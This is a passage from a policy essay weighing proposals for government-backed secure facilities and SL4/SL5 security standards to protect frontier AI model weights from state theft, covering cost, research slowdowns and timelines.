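Like IAPS, Nevo expects companies to spend too little on security on their own, partly because a company that spends heavily falls behind competitors that do not. He proposes a government programme that starts with a feasibility study and small pilot facilities for running finished models. In an emergency, these could house a model that is found to be dangerous after training. Full-scale facilities would follow, owned by the government and run with private partners.

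Some people think a standard such as SL4, which stops all but the most sophisticated state attacks, would fail when it mattered most. A reader commenting on *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI safety will require, argues that if the weights of a transformative model are among the most valuable objects in the world, states will make stealing them a top priority, and that SL4 is not designed to stop such operations.

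Cost is an obvious objection, since Nevo estimates that full-scale facilities would require tens of billions of dollars. For example, a facility that cost $30 billion and reduced the chance of a theft by 30 percentage points over its lifetime would be worth building only if a theft would cause more than $100 billion in damage. A government might expect that much damage from the theft of a model that helps design weapons, but a company would bear only part of it. The industry may still be able to fund such a facility, since Anthropic alone raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

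Slower research may be a bigger obstacle. Rosen says the necessary changes include isolating systems from outside networks and limiting staff access, which could delay new models. A 10 percent slowdown would set a company back about five weeks a year. Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, which suggests that isolation is easier for finished models than for research.

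Some of RAND's experts thought SL5 could not work in a system that people use every day. Nevo says no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. Nobody can test this properly without help from a government that carries out such operations.

A defence can be worth having even if the strongest attacker could eventually defeat it. A system that reliably stops OC4 attackers forces a state to mount an OC5 operation, and states can carry out only a few of those. This is a strong argument for reaching SL4 quickly, but it also weakens the case for accepting any sacrifice to go further.

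The objections apply mainly to putting every model under SL5 protection. They are much weaker against building a pilot facility or preparing the parts that take longest, such as tamper-resistant accelerators, suitable buildings and legal authority for deeper vetting. A company could then reserve SL5 for models too dangerous to put in a public service.

*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development. Anthropic thinks it plausible that AI could automate the work of top research teams as early as 2027. If both are right, companies will have models that capable years before they have SL5 facilities. In the meantime, they would have to delay those models, restrict who can use them, or accept that a determined state could steal them.
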